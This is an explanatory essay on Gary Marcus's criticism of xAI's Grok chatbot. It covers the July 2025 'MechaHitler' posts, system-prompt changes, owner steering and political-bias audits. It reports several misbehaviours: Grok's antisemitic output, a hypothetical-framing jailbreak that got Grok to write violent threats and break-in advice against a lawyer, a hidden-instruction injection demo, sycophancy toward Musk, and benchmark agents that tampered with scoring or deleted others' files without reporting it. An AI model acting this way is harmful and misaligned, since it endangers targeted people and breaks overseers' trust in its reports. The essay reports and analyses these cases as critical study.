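# Gary Marcus on Elon Musk's xAI and the Grok chatbot

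## What is Grok, and what happened to it in July 2025?

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University, and one of the best-known critics of large language models. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Marcus has argued for years that such systems imitate language without a dependable grasp of facts, and in 2023 he urged the US Senate to regulate them. In 2025 he wrote a series of essays about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. He argued that Musk was trying to make Grok spread his opinions, that xAI could not control it, and that both were reasons for regulation. Grok's most notorious episode came on 8 July 2025, when it posted praise of Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

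Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year after he bought the social network Twitter, now X. In April 2023, according to Wikipedia, he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he intended to build "TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI", because he worried that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, writes that Musk wanted Grok to be an alternative to left-leaning chatbots, and that programmers worked under his direction to rid its answers of "woke ideology". Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported that Musk's rocket company acquired xAI in February 2026. Isidore (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX acquires xAI, merging his two most ambitious companies*, gives earlier valuations of $800 billion for SpaceX and $230 billion for xAI.

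Grok takes its name from a Robert Heinlein novel, where the word is a verb for a form of understanding. xAI released it in November 2023 and advertised its "rebellious streak". Grok is most visible on X, where a user who tags @grok under a post, perhaps asking "is this real?", gets a short public reply. Users can also talk to Grok privately in a separate tab. During the July episode, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *No, Grok, No* that the two versions behave quite differently.

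### Four places to change an answer

A company that dislikes its chatbot's answers can intervene at four points. The first is pre-training, in which the model learns from a vast body of text, such as encyclopedias, textbooks and forum posts, until it can continue almost any passage. To change what the model learned at this stage, the company has to choose different text and repeat the longest part of the work. The next is post-training, in which developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward and penalise its outputs, so that it acts like an assistant and follows instructions. This also takes time and money, as well as some judgment in choosing the examples.

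The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, is much easier to change. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, explained in a CNN report carried by the Texas television station KVIA that when a user asks for puppy names, the model receives a much longer text, which begins with the model's name and instructions to be helpful, concise and polite. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can change behaviour quickly, without a full update. The underlying model stays the same, though. The presenter of *MechaHitler*, an 80,000 Hours documentary about the episode, calls this the shallowest possible fix because new wording can only bring out different behaviour that the model already learned in training. Developers also cannot easily predict which behaviour that will be. Himanshu Tyagi, a co-founder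 of the AI company Sentient, told CNN that nobody understands well how unlocking one behaviour affects the others.

Live material is the last of the four, and outsiders can influence it as well as xAI. Grok reads posts on X and pages on the web while it composes an answer. In February 2025 the independent researcher Simon Willison described a demonstration by Fabian Stelzer, who had posted a message on X containing a nonsense keyword and disguised instructions. From then on, anyone who typed the keyword to Grok got a haiku praising an AI service named Glif, even though xAI had changed nothing.

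### Sixteen hours

By xAI's account, an update to the software feeding the X bot added a block of old instructions to the model's prompt at about 11 p.m. California time on Monday 7 July. xAI was supposed to have people monitoring Grok around the clock after an earlier scandal, but according to 80,000 Hours nobody at the company noticed until the next morning. Users in Poland, where it was already 8 a.m. on Tuesday when the update went out, saw the change first. Grok had answered their political questions in a neutral tone on Monday, but now it was posting obscenities about a Polish politician.

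At about 8 a.m. Pacific time on Tuesday, an account under the name Cindy Steinberg began celebrating the deaths of children in that weekend's floods in Texas, which had struck a Christian summer camp. The account was fake, with a stolen photograph and a surname its creator had apparently picked to sound Jewish. Grok treated the account as real and also claimed to recognise the woman in a screenshot of a video. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) found what appears to be the same video on TikTok from 2021, and no sign that the woman was connected to the account.

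Grok's reply attached an antisemitic catchphrase to the surname. When users asked what it meant, Grok spelled out the stereotype. Far-right users noticed, including Andrew Torba, founder of the social network Gab. When a user commenting under Torba's post asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", Grok named Hitler. Members of Congress later wrote in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that the chatbot had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour.

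The name "MechaHitler" belongs to a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*, and a user introduced it. In one exchange Grok had to choose between that name and an antisemitic coinage, and it picked MechaHitler with the proviso "if forced". Mowshowitz thought it was only a bit of a stretch to say that Grok had proclaimed itself MechaHitler, because the reply added approving adjectives to the name. Later posts used the name freely.

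Other users used Grok to target Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and Democrat with a large following on X. Grok at first refused to write about assaulting him, but complied when users presented the request as a hypothetical. It then produced violent sexual fantasies and a list of tools for breaking into his house. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that it also used the times of Stancil's posts to work out when he was likely to be asleep. Stancil spoke of "hundreds and hundreds" of such messages. For him this was more than offensive speech, because strangers were publicly collecting practical advice on how to attack him at home.

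xAI disabled the bot at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, a little over sixteen hours after the update. For a while the account could still answer with images. That evening the company announced that it was removing the posts and had taken steps to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned the next morning without giving a reason; her departure had reportedly been months in the making.

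### Two changes to the prompt

Accounts of the episode often merge two separate changes, one of which xAI made openly. On Sunday 6 July, at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time according to The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, the company added lines to the system prompt that it publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub. The new lines instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. Because the prompt was public, reporters and outside experts used this change to explain the antisemitic posts that appeared two days later. NPR did so, and Willison offered the same explanation on 10 July as his best guess. The explanation seemed more likely because xAI had deleted the "politically incorrect" line on the night of Tuesday 8 July.

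Then, late on Friday 11 July in California (12 July further east), xAI published a fuller statement that blamed different text. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. The Monday-night update, xAI wrote, had accidentally revived a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning old ones that the company no longer intended to use. Among other things they told Grok that it was "maximally based", internet slang for saying what one thinks regardless of who objects. xAI's engineers ran ablations, in which one removes parts of a system to see which of them matter, and settled on three culprits:

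- a line telling Grok to tell it like it is and not fear offending "people who are politically correct";
- a line telling it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply;
- a line telling it to reply like a human, keep things engaging and not repeat information already in the post.

Willison reproduced the passage on 12 July and corrected his earlier guess, because the line about offending people does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. Other sentences in the shelved instructions, about being "extremely skeptical" and not deferring to mainstream media, match the prompt that xAI published on 16 May, which Saeedy quotes. Those sentences had been in public use for weeks without an incident like the one on 8 July, which gives some support to xAI's decision to blame other lines.

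An instruction about tone could have such a large effect because a language model writes a reply by continuing the text it is given. For Grok on X, that text includes the system prompt, the thread, and any search results. An instruction to reflect the tone therefore produces a friendly reply to a friendly post, but makes another slur the natural continuation of a string of slurs. The instruction not to repeat what the thread already contains also pushes the model to add something of its own. X then publishes the reply under Grok's name, and it becomes part of the context the next time someone in the thread tags the bot. A user's provocation thus returns as Grok's own opinion, slightly worse each time. xAI similarly wrote that the prompt lines led Grok to reinforce "any previously user-triggered leanings".

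80,000 Hours conjectures that if Grok was also searching X for current posts, it may have been reading its own worst replies while it wrote, since those were the ones people copied and shared. How Grok's search works is not public, and this remains a guess.

Some of Grok's posts that day fit the mirroring explanation well. Early on, Grok praised Hitler to a user who baited it, then called him a genocidal monster in response to a follow-up question. One would expect that from a program that mirrors whoever is talking to it, not from one with a settled new ideology. The Steinberg exchange fits less well. The provocation there came from a caricature of a callous leftist, and Grok seems to have added the antisemitic catchphrase itself. Engadget also reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. Mirroring can explain why Grok adopted a certain voice, but Grok must already have been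 able to produce it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because language models are initially trained on unfiltered online text.

### xAI, Musk and the doubters

On 9 July, before xAI had published its findings, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". Some users were certainly trying to manipulate it. 80,000 Hours looked up the account that introduced the name MechaHitler and found posts going back years about resurrecting Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had goaded into praising Hitler in 2016. Musk's explanation is compatible with xAI's, but it emphasizes the users' role. If xAI's statement is right, Grok was so compliant on 8 July because of instructions in xAI's own software.

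According to 80,000 Hours, Musk also announced, hours after the bot came back, that xAI was giving up on fixing the problem through the system prompt. He said he had spent several hours on it and found it too hard to avoid MechaHitler without ending up with a left-wing Grok. This remark is harder to reconcile with the official story, because if stray instructions were the whole cause, deleting them should have been enough.

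On 11 July, twenty House members sent Musk seven questions, which the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer published in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025). They asked what xAI had changed when Musk announced on 4 July that Grok had "improved" significantly, and why an observer should not conclude that the posts reflected Grok's training data. They relied partly on posts in which Grok credited "Elon's recent tweaks" for its new freedom. Those posts are weak evidence because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, a model's statements about how its makers have configured it are unreliable.

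xAI replied in August. Its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" in a letter that Jewish Insider obtained. Lim wrote that the incident involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), and that the fault lay only in the layer connecting Grok to X. Contemporary reports that the private version of Grok behaved normally support this. Representative Tom Suozzi, one of the authors of the House letter, called the response thorough. Yet nothing in Jewish Insider's account of it explains what the 4 July improvement had consisted of. A second group of lawmakers, most of them senators, wrote on 21 July to ask what tests xAI had run before its updates and whether these had shown any warning signs. They seem to have got nowhere: the Office of Senator Jacky Rosen's *During Rosen Questioning, Trump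 Administration Refuses to Directly Commit* quotes Rosen telling a later Senate hearing that xAI "failed to answer any of our questions".

Several people outside xAI doubted that a prompt could be the whole explanation. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, thought the idea credulous, since nobody gets other companies' models to produce Nazism and rape fantasies with a small change of wording. Mowshowitz was confident that the "politically incorrect" line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He presumed that xAI had fine-tuned the model, and raised the possibility of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples produces broadly bad behaviour. But both men wrote before xAI's statement and were judging the public line, which was much less provocative than the shelved instructions. Bicking's complaint still partly holds, because even if the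 prompt did trigger the behaviour, firmer safety training should have made it harder to trigger.

Much of this remains unverified. xAI's statement gives the conclusions of its ablations but not the outputs, so outsiders have to take the diagnosis on trust. There is also some doubt about which model was involved. Czopek and Willison took it to be Grok 3, while 80,000 Hours cites "decent evidence" that xAI had quietly switched to a newer reasoning model over the weekend. Lim's denial does not obviously cover an upgrade a few days before, since it concerns changes "involved in this incident". Mowshowitz warned that messages to Grok can carry invisible instructions, so replies that look spontaneous in screenshots may have been prompted by text that readers can't see.

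### The name comes back

xAI unveiled Grok 4 late on 9 July, the day after the posts. It had planned the launch beforehand, and Musk did not directly address the malfunction during the presentation. Within days the new model was in trouble over the same name. When a user asked for its surname, Grok 4, which has none, searched the web, found the viral meme about MechaHitler and answered accordingly. Nobody had to provoke it, and xAI's explanation this time involved no shelved instructions. News and jokes about 8 July had simply become part of the live material that Grok reads.

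On 15 July xAI announced a fix for this and for Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions. To fix the surname problem, it again changed the system prompt, adding a line that told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. Soon afterwards it added the words "even when asked".

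## Can Musk make Grok say what he wants?

Marcus began warning about Grok five months before it called itself MechaHitler, and over those months he changed his mind about how much control Musk had over it. In February 2025 he believed Musk had already built a propaganda machine. By June he thought Musk had tried to build one and failed, and would now attempt something more drastic.

### From a screenshot to "white genocide"

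Marcus based his February warning on a screenshot that Musk posted just before xAI announced Grok 3. It showed what looked like an answer from the new model attacking The Information, a technology news site. In *Elon Musk's terrifying vision for AI*, Marcus called Grok 3 "a nuclear propaganda weapon" and wrote that Musk had built a model that "spouts propaganda in his image". He could not check this because the model was not yet public, and in a footnote he described the image only as "allegedly" from Grok 3.

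After its release, Grok 3 proved ineffective as propaganda. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that some users got answers saying Musk "spreads lies". Users also shared screenshots of answers saying that Musk and Donald Trump both deserved the death penalty. Someone at xAI did try to shield the two men with an instruction, which users found in the system prompt, to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had acted without asking anyone. He said that Musk had no part in it and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. When Fortune tried the same questions, it got the answer that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

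A quieter change seems to have lasted longer. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reports that in April Grok stopped answering directly when users asked who spread the most disinformation on X, and began treating the question as a matter of opinion.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot on X. For several hours Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim popular on the far right, in replies about a baseball player's salary, the name of a streaming service and cuts to Medicaid. Musk, who comes from South Africa, was posting about the persecution of white people there at the time. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The Associated Press report in Newsday attributes the change to an employee, whom the company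 did not name. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to set up the round-the-clock monitoring that failed in July.

Whoever wrote the instruction got Grok to bring up the subject, but not to argue much for the claim. In its reply about the baseball player, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and then listed arguments for it.

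That week, in *Has Grok lost its mind and mind-melded with its owner?*, Marcus wrote that he was no longer sure Grok had written the attack on The Information, and that Musk "may well have faked the screenshot". He still predicted that powerful people would sooner or later use language models to shape what others think. The evidence for this was now better because many people had seen the May replies for themselves, although nothing public tied the change to Musk personally.

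### The argument of June 2025

In June, Marcus wrote in *1984, but with LLMs* that nobody had managed to reproduce the answer in Musk's screenshot, and that Grok 3 had given him an answer much closer to the consensus view. He also offered an explanation for why Musk had failed.

Marcus argued that language models need so much text that developers use everything they can scrape. Since "there is only one internet", they all train on more or less the same material. The models repeat the many opinions in it without reasoning their way to a consistent position, so their own "opinions" are bland and middling, perhaps with a slight liberal bias. Marcus placed Grok a little closer to the centre than its rivals, but still far from Musk's views. A developer can use fine-tuning to make a model differ more from its rivals, but Marcus expected this to make it less accurate. An owner who wants a very different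 outlook therefore has to change the training text.

Musk had just announced a plan to do that. According to The Decoder, the next version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain the model on the result. For this, Musk asked X users to send in "divisive facts", which he described as politically incorrect but true. Marcus called this plan rewriting history.

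In a footnote, Marcus also doubted that the plan would work, because the internet is too big to edit by hand and automating the job to Musk's satisfaction would be difficult. A model trained on doctored text might also do worse on benchmarks, which Musk might not accept. One could add that, on Marcus's own premises, the editing would be done by Grok, whose opinions were what Musk wanted to get rid of.

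Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model and launched in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, gives some idea of what such an editor produces. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) opens with the article on Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who signed a law restricting abortion in 2019. Wikipedia reports the signing neutrally, while Grokipedia introduces DeWine as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". This is only one example, and the overall shift appears to be small. Two earlier comparisons, summarised in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), found that both encyclopedias mostly frame politics from the left and that Grokipedia is modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. That is roughly what Marcus's footnote would lead one to expect, but it doesn't show whether xAI has trained Grok on the rewritten articles.

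Marcus's argument is weakest on fine-tuning. He gives no evidence that it reduces accuracy, and he mentions "special prompting" only in passing, although xAI had been using prompts to change Grok all year.

### How a slanted model affects its users

Marcus's fear of steered chatbots draws on experiments from Mor Naaman's laboratory at Cornell Tech, which he had mentioned to the US Senate in 2023. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The rest got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. These suggestions argued for social media for 508 people and against it for the other 491.

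People who had a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts, a difference of half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). Some of this effect came from convenience, since people who wrote quickly were more affected. But the assistants also shifted attitudes. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, against 35% of the control group. The effects on attitudes were small by the usual standards (d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and d = 0.19 for the critical one). Few people noticed the slant, and even among participants who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced.

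Marcus also quoted an early version of a follow-up that *Science Advances* published in March 2026. Its two experiments involved more than 2,500 people and covered subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. This included people who had accepted none of the suggestions. A disclaimer that the AI can make mistakes did not help.

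None of these experiments involved Grok. Unlike an anonymous writing assistant, Grok has an owner whose politics are famous, which could blunt its influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT, which tried to correct a misconception they held about economics. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people had first read a warning that its training data favoured the other party's sources. In February Marcus had worried most about slant that people do not notice. People are likely to notice when a chatbot brings up South Africa in an answer about baseball, so the danger he describes depends on an owner being able to steer a chatbot subtly.

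Jakesch and colleagues' attempt to steer a model bears on Marcus's June argument. They used hidden instructions, much as xAI does, and these worked until a participant argued firmly for the other side. The model then began to follow the participant, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. With both instructions in place, 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested took the intended side. They also tried fine-tuning, but it did not consistently produce the intended opinion. The study tested one old model on one mild topic, so it only slightly supports Marcus's doubts about fine-tuning. It does show that an owner can steer a model most of the time on a single subject without changing the training data.

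### Siding with Musk unasked

Grok may sometimes have deferred to Musk without being told to. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinion on a controversial question before giving its own. Willison, in *Grok* (2025), reproduced this on the first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Grok's visible reasoning showed it searching X for Musk's posts on the subject, on the grounds that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then answered "Israel".

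Willison didn't think the system prompt told Grok to look up Musk's views. Grok readily recited its prompt, which did not mention Musk and told it to look for sources representing all sides. He guessed that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its own because it had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. The behaviour was also inconsistent. When another user tried the question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead, found none on X, and eventually chose "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok produced a long comparison table.

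xAI confirmed most of this on 15 July. It said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". The company added a line to the prompt telling Grok to give its own independent analysis. Nothing in xAI's account rules out that training had encouraged the habit, but if Willison is right, a chatbot can drift towards its owner's views simply because it knows who the owner is.

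In November 2025 Grok began flattering Musk. It ranked him among the ten greatest minds in history and rated his overall fitness above that of the basketball player LeBron James. Users tested how far the flattery would go. PC Gamer's *Grok AI temporarily so sycophantic it claims Elon Musk is the best* lists some of the results, including the opinion that Musk would have built a more resilient Soviet state, and faster, and a number of obscene accomplishments. The posts disappeared, and Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into "absurdly positive" statements about him. That explains the obscene claims but is less convincing for the rest, because many of the prompts were open-ended, as The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler-loving chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* points out. PC Gamer had no direct evidence that Musk had taken steps to make Grok more flattering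 but thought it extremely likely, and if he did, the flattery went much further than he wanted.

### Measuring Grok's politics

In 2025 the New York Times gathered more systematic evidence than these anecdotes. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under the successive system prompts that xAI had used that year. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes one case in which Musk seems to have got what he asked for. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June Musk complained about a Grok reply that called right-wing violence deadlier, and promised a fix. Under the prompt of 6 July, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

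By 11 July the updates had moved more than half of Grok's other answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, according to the passage of the Times article in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Most of the answers that moved left were about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

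The Times also tested the version that xAI sells to businesses, which runs without these prompts. Its answers were more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Marcus was therefore right that the underlying model had remained similar to its competitors. But he was wrong if he meant that an owner must rewrite the training data to make a model answer differently, because a few sentences in a prompt had changed many of Grok's answers.

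By 2026 Grok differed more from other models. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in twenty political role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven leaned left, with averages between about +25 and +39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The AI models that did the scoring gave a deliberately balanced answer about +15, so Grok was further to the right of balance than its score suggests, and the others were less far to the left.

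In the most detailed test, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. Scripted users revealed a political identity in small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. The systems differed widely. On abortion, Google's Gemma refused to answer every time, while OpenAI's GPT nearly always answered. This suggests that developers' choices after initial training have a considerable effect, even if the models were trained on much the same internet text.

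Grok 4.3 usually declined to take a side on abortion. When it did take one, it agreed with conservatives and gave liberals answers near the middle or somewhat to the right. On climate change, it scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when given no information about the user, but only 6.8 with strong sceptics. The scores of four of the other systems barely changed. Grok condemned Nazism every time, even when the user sympathised with it.

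Timoneda had also run the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the main study. The table gives the average position of the answers that took a side, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 9.2 | 3.9 to 4.7, depending on the turn |
| Moderately conservative | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative | 0 (two answers only) | 0.8 |

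Grok 3 gave users on both the left and the right the answers they wanted to hear, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. The numbers are rough because they exclude the many refusals and rely on a single AI judge. They do not show a uniform move to the right, since moderate conservatives got milder answers from Grok 4.3 than from Grok 3. Timoneda notes that the change fits Musk's public statements, but that an outsider cannot tell whether xAI intended it or it was a side effect of other training decisions.

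Grok is easy to steer crudely. Someone with access to its prompt can put a subject into its replies overnight, or push most of its answers on the economy to the right. It is harder to give Grok the opinions Musk wants on the subjects he chooses without changing its other answers, and the public record shows at most isolated successes, such as the answer about political violence. Marcus claimed in June that Musk could not get Grok to share his beliefs. He was mostly right that its answers would not closely match Musk's views, but he underestimated Musk's ability to shift them in that direction.

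Grok 4.3 may be a step towards more controlled changes to the chatbot's answers, which would be much harder to detect. Users spotted the "white genocide" replies within hours. But if refusals count as neutral, Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 have almost the same average answer on abortion, 5.1 and 4.7 respectively. Timoneda could see the difference between them only by having kept the earlier conversations, because Grok 3 is no longer available to test.

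## Does the episode show that language models are poorly aligned?

xAI may have steered Grok so roughly because the company was bad at it, or because the methods that all developers use are bad. Marcus, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, blamed both. He wrote the essay soon after the MechaHitler posts, and most of it is about the danger he saw in Musk. It also contains a short argument about alignment, the work of making an AI system behave as intended and within acceptable limits:

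1. A handful of tiny changes to Grok's instructions had "huge, unpredicted consequences".
2. xAI's main method of alignment must therefore be trial and error.
3. The whole idea of building alignment "through training data alone is a mess".
4. Without systems that can "represent and reason about moral principles", it is hard to see how this could ever work.

Marcus moves from one company's mistake to a claim about language models in general without spelling out the connection. According to xAI, the fault lay in a few lines of the prompt, and nobody had touched the training data. Presumably his reasoning is that a prompt only brings out what is already in the model, and that xAI's later training had not firmly suppressed what Grok had picked up from the internet. Marcus quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called an alignment plan terrible if it relies on the internet not being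 stupid. Patrick Hall told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts".

The charge of trial and error is fair. xAI identified the three troublesome lines only after the event. A week later it changed the prompt again to address Grok 4's surname problem, and promised "further adjustments as needed" in a statement Willison quotes. But other developers also work by trial and error. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, respond to misbehaviour. They guess at the cause, run experiments, and try fixes until one also works on a test that does not resemble the training.

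Training a known failing out of a model can be quite effective when there are good tests for it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents do this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Each agent took one failing, such as deception or flattery, proposed a training method to correct it, trained the model for about half an hour, and repeated the process to improve the model's score on publicly available safety tests. Across ten failings, the best methods also worked on a test the agents had not been optimising for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

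The approach works only if someone has already described the failing and found a way to measure it. Praise of Hitler easily meets that condition. Microsoft's Tay had produced it in 2016, and xAI could have checked for it before every update. Marcus's point about trial and error is therefore mainly a complaint about xAI's testing.

### A promise from Grok

Marcus also tried to improve Grok himself. In *Sex, Violence, and Ethics*, he describes how a user asked it for ways to get attention from as many people as possible, regardless of the consequences. Marcus criticised the answer and offered a better one as an example. Grok replied that it would include similar elements in future, but he was correcting it again a few hours later.

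Several readers objected that Marcus, of all people, should know that chatting with a language model does not retrain it. Grok's promise was just a plausible continuation of the conversation. Some worried that the post would encourage people who already believe they can teach a chatbot by arguing with it. Marcus replied that he had held the conversation "for expository purposes", to show how these tools behave and fail to learn.

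The readers were right about the mechanism, so the broken promise is not evidence either way about whether training can align a model. The model was still wrong to make the promise. It should have told Marcus that it would not retain his advice after the conversation ended.

### Would another chatbot have done the same?

Marcus himself raises the main objection to his argument. "None of this is inevitable in LLMs," he writes, and most other major models do not share Grok's antisocial tendencies unless someone tries much harder to get around their safeguards. If other companies build better-behaved models with broadly the same methods, those methods cannot be the whole problem.

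Giving ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the three lines that xAI blamed, along with the threads from 8 July, could help to decide between the two explanations. At least some of them should begin to mirror the slurs if the weakness is common to language models, but they should refuse or answer mildly if the fault lay in xAI's training. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so Mowshowitz's confidence in these three models remains a prediction.

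Other companies' models have also gone wrong. In *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*, Tufekci argues that developers can nudge language models but not control them. One example is Google's Gemini, which drew Black Nazis and female popes in 2024 after Google had instructed it not to make people excessively white and male. Google is much larger than xAI, and its well-meant instruction still overshot badly, though the result was absurd rather than hateful. The Week's *Grok brings to light wider AI antisemitism* has an example closer to Grok, a study described by the computer scientist Ashique KhudaBukhsh in which a model "would often go after Jewish people" even when the initial prompt had not mentioned them.

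The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, made a more systematic comparison in *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). It held more than 25,000 chats with six models, and human and AI evaluators judged how well each model recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist content. Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* lists the scores out of 100: Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Meta's Llama 31 and Grok 21. The tests ran from August to October 2025, so Grok came last even after xAI had a month or more to react to the scandal. But Llama scored closer to Grok than to ChatGPT, and a model can score low because it pushes back weakly, even if it never praises Hitler.

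Some explanations blame what Musk wanted. Max Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, thinks a bad prompt and altered training data probably both contributed, and that Grok may also have been imitating Musk. If so, the same prompt should have had less effect on a model with a different owner. The economist Paul Krugman, in *The Road to MechaHitler*, argues that language models usually summarise informed opinion quite well, and that much of what Musk calls political correctness is an accurate description of reality. In his view, xAI had to make Grok accept conspiracy theories, many of them antisemitic, to move it to the right. He concludes that there is no known way to make an AI "MAGA-friendly" without also making it "vile and insane".

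Timoneda's results for Grok 4.3 are evidence against this, since the model could side with conservatives on abortion and still condemn Nazism. Krugman's argument is stronger on factual questions, because the model made concessions to climate sceptics.

Mowshowitz called the affair a "Skill Issue", meaning that a competent developer could have avoided it. He quoted a pseudonymous poster, Roon, who wrote that giving a model a political outlook properly takes great care and "thousands of examples of tasteful responses to touchy questions", and that trying to do it with a prompt produces "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". Mowshowitz added that one should not assume a company that lacks a skill will acquire it.

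### Cheating as a comparison

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, allows a broader comparison of developers. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

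The table shows some of the results. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
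| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Grok 4.7 cheated about twelve times as often as Claude Fable 5.2, as one would expect if xAI takes less care. But Google has both a model that cheated relatively little and the one that cheated most, so a developer's general competence does not fully explain the differences. The test also does not measure hate speech, and a company could train a chatbot never to praise Hitler and still sell an agent that cheats half the time.

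Training methods seem to matter a good deal. The UK's AI Security Institute studied cheating by OpenAI and Anthropic models in hacking exercises, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's conclusion that the behaviour is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model". Even so, neither developer had eliminated it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute also reported that when it asked models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

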